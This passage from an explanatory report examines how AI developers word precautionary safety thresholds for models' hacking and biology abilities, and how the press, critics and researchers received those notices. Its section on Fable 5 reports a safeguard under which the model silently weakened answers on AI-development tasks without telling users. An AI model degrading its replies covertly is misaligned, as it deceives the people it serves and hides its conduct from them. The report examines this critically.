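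| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws | When safeguards would allow a wider release | No general access | Details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found |
| Astra, first notice (7 August 2026) | Significant advances in programming and hacking | Whether it was Critical | Nothing specific | Test scores |
| Astra, update (1 September 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | How often safeguards would interrupt legitimate work | Tasks that might slow down, pause or stop | The names of the browser and operating system it had broken into |

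Anthropic explained its position more fully than OpenAI did, though their biology announcements sound alike. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, would keep testing, and might remove the protections afterwards. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, which a company could truthfully say whether it thought the ability very unlikely or almost certain. Neither company gave a probability.

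OpenAI's wording on Astra changed as its evidence grew. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical. On 18 August, it said it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it said it believed Astra did. By the release two days later, OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach Critical, without qualification. Because OpenAI used the same threshold each time and dated each notice, readers could follow how its view changed.

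Anthropic expressed little doubt about what Mythos Preview could do, but was less sure when its safeguards would allow a wider release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of the restricted release, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws.

OpenAI gave users the most practical detail in its September update on Astra. If the monitor for unauthorised actions paused a task, people using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex might be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI warned that the task would stop for developers who had built Astra into their own software, so a company that planned to leave Astra working overnight could prepare for that.

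### Why developers hold back details

Anthropic may never be able to safely publish the biological attack scenarios it withheld. A company can describe a software flaw after people have installed a fix, because the flaw is then far less useful to attackers, but no fix can make instructions for growing a virus useless. Outsiders may therefore be able to check claims about hacking within months, while much of the evidence about biology stays secret.

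On the day of the announcement, readers had to take most of the claims about Mythos Preview on trust. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could discuss only about 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found, because software maintainers had not yet fixed the rest. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some of the undisclosed flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Readers cannot reconstruct the document from its hash, but once they have the document, they can recompute the hash to check that not even one word has changed. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainers, so a flaw it reported on 7 April should have become public by 20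 August.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April and has not altered it since, but not that the flaw is serious. As evidence of severity, Carlini and colleagues offered a review of 198 of the model's reports by outside contractors, who gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. That is reassuring, but Anthropic hired the contractors and sent them the findings it rated most severe, so the 198 reports may not be typical of the thousands that remained.

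### How doubt gets lost

On 18 July 2025, within a day of OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent, Fortune covered the launch under a headline that left out most of the statement's doubt. According to the headline, OpenAI had warned that the product "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development" (Nolan, 2025). This was not plainly false, because some help with a weapon is a lower bar than the High threshold. But someone who read only the headline would probably think OpenAI had found that the product met that threshold, when it lacked definitive evidence of this.

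OpenAI had decided to *treat* ChatGPT agent as High. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had *classified* it as High, and then that this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is how OpenAI defines the High threshold, but OpenAI had not found that the model met it.

Further down, Nolan quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to create severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Barak also wrote that the risk was "very real".

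Company staff can be blunter than the official announcements, so journalists are not solely to blame when the public misses the uncertainty. Obsolete quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on whether someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." Kaplan said "might", but readers can remember COVID much more easily than an undetermined safety level. OpenAI's chief executive left out the doubt when he wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High.

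The first reports on Astra were more careful. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) opened with "cannot rule out", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Fortune reported that Astra met the threshold on 1 September, just after OpenAI announced it.

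OpenAI's wording may have made it easier for journalists to drop the qualifier. "Treat as High" is easily shortened to "High", whereas "cannot rule out" is hard to shorten without noticing that the meaning has changed. A handful of articles is too few to be sure of this.

### Praise for acting early

Some biosecurity specialists welcomed OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which praised the company for applying the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk". Teran thought such precaution was essential with emerging technologies and wanted other developers to copy it.

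Teran praised the decision to act early but did not assume that the safeguards would work. OpenAI had sorted biology requests into three levels, blocking the most dangerous and usually giving only general answers to those that might also have a legitimate use. Teran asked how well this system would withstand jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for fuller access, and how quickly it would notice an attacker.

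The restriction on Mythos Preview also had independent support from the software developer Simon Willison, although it meant he could not use the model himself. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he found the security risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Warning the public that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the accusation with the public evidence.

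The charge is weak for writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain. The two had seemed equal partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests.

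The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was notably better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

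In a later update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the increase may be due to Mozilla searching harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

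On this evidence, Anthropic's warning was good publicity and largely true. Withholding the model from most customers was an expensive way to advertise it, though Anthropic did not give up all the income. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

### Warnings and regulation

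Warnings can also encourage governments to adopt policies that suit the company that issues them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, raises this problem in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese companies distil its models, and people in Washington have seriously discussed acting against those companies. Lambert thinks Anthropic has not published enough facts for outsiders to fully believe its claims. If he is right, the government could restrict Anthropic's competitors on evidence that only Anthropic has seen.

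Readers could be similarly suspicious of the Glasswing announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That may be correct, but it is also convenient for Anthropic as a leading American AI company.

Anthropic's own account of its precautions is some evidence against the charge that it exaggerates danger to get regulation, because it includes admissions that a company trying to frighten legislators would have little reason to make. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would help create consensus about AI risks, but in its February 2026 announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it wrote that this had mostly not happened. It also wrote that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

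The case for extending these safeguards to competitors is weak partly because they would be paying for them because of another developer's suspicion about a model they cannot examine. The developer has seen the tests and can choose to pay to protect its own model on a suspicion. An announcement full of doubt is also easy to use on either side of a political argument, since supporters of regulation can quote "High capability" and opponents can quote "not have definitive evidence".

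### The charge that "precautionary" hides a crossed threshold

Other critics worry that companies understate the danger. A developer that has privately concluded its model crosses a threshold could call the protections precautionary to make the model sound safer, or to avoid the duties that come with crossing it.

Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its policy did not publicly define ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could have replied instead that it had adopted ASL-3 only as a precaution and had not really reached that level. The spokesperson's reply answers the accusation of a broken promise, but it also means that Anthropic had removed the promise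 before it came due. Anthropic had at least described the abilities that would call for ASL-4, so it could test the model against them.

People who suspect concealment can also cite the blunter remarks by Barak and Kaplan, which suggest that some staff took the danger more seriously than a reader might guess from the phrase "precautionary approach". But both also expressed doubt, so their remarks don't show that either company had secretly found that a model crossed a threshold.

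A developer can also leave open whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that it may go into less detail on this question if it has already put the necessary protections in place. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help novices with known weapons, but acknowledged that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. A model could therefore be over the threshold the whole time it is on the market without Anthropic saying so.

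Anthropic disclosed the danger in that system card, however. It judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader would have understood from the full summary that the risk was serious, but not from the threshold result alone.

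### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic hid one precaution from the people it affected. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to tell users about every switch to Claude Opus 4.8. It described the hidden safeguard, which applied to developing AI models, in the 319-page system card but did not list it in the launch post.

This safeguard covered requests for help with tasks such as building the systems that train advanced models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lacked good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, including the statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal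 activity, or using a version of the model with a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic expected most of the weakened answers to go to fewer than one in a thousand organisations, but users could not tell which answers had been weakened.

Criticism began within hours. Willison, who had accepted the restriction on Mythos Preview, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected other reactions, including that of Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path. He said Anthropic could still use its best model to advance AI while hindering everyone else, so progress would continue and the imbalance of power would grow.

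Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was describing damage to the credibility of safety measures in general. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch, which made a commercial motive easier to suspect.

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and give developers using the model in their own software a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also gave a national security reason for keeping the restriction, which was that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. This reason is compatible with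 the worry about less careful developers, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it at the start.

The next day, Anthropic published a revised system card with a dated list of changes that mentions the safeguard's new behaviour. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly to correct the problem but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust. Howard's objection still applied, because Anthropic had made the restriction visible without lifting it.

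### What a clear notice contains

These cases suggest five things that a developer should include when it announces a precaution:

- the threshold in question, with its full definition;
- the main evidence that the model has crossed it and the main evidence that it has not, preferably with a rough probability;
- the protections, including which of them the developer's framework requires;
- the effect on users, especially those whose legitimate work is close to the danger;
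- the results that would lead the developer to keep, strengthen or remove the protections, and when it expects to have them.

A developer can explain these decisions without publishing instructions for an attack. It can report a model's score without releasing the test questions, and it can say that it is withholding information and why.

OpenAI's first notice about Astra, published on 7 August 2026, does well on two of the five. OpenAI gave both definitions of the Critical threshold and said plainly that it had not determined whether Astra met either. It also listed its measures in detail.

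The notice is much weaker on evidence. OpenAI mentioned "significant advancements" and expert assessments but gave no scores, named no tests and offered no reasons to think Astra might fall short. It had reached its conclusion only the night before, so it may not have had figures ready to publish. It also did not tell customers how the precautions might affect them, which is more excusable because the model was not yet on sale.

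OpenAI's only statement about what would change the decision was that it was still testing. It could have added, for example, that it would consider the question settled if Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without help, and that it expected an answer within a month. Readers could then have compared the September results with a standard OpenAI had set before seeing them.
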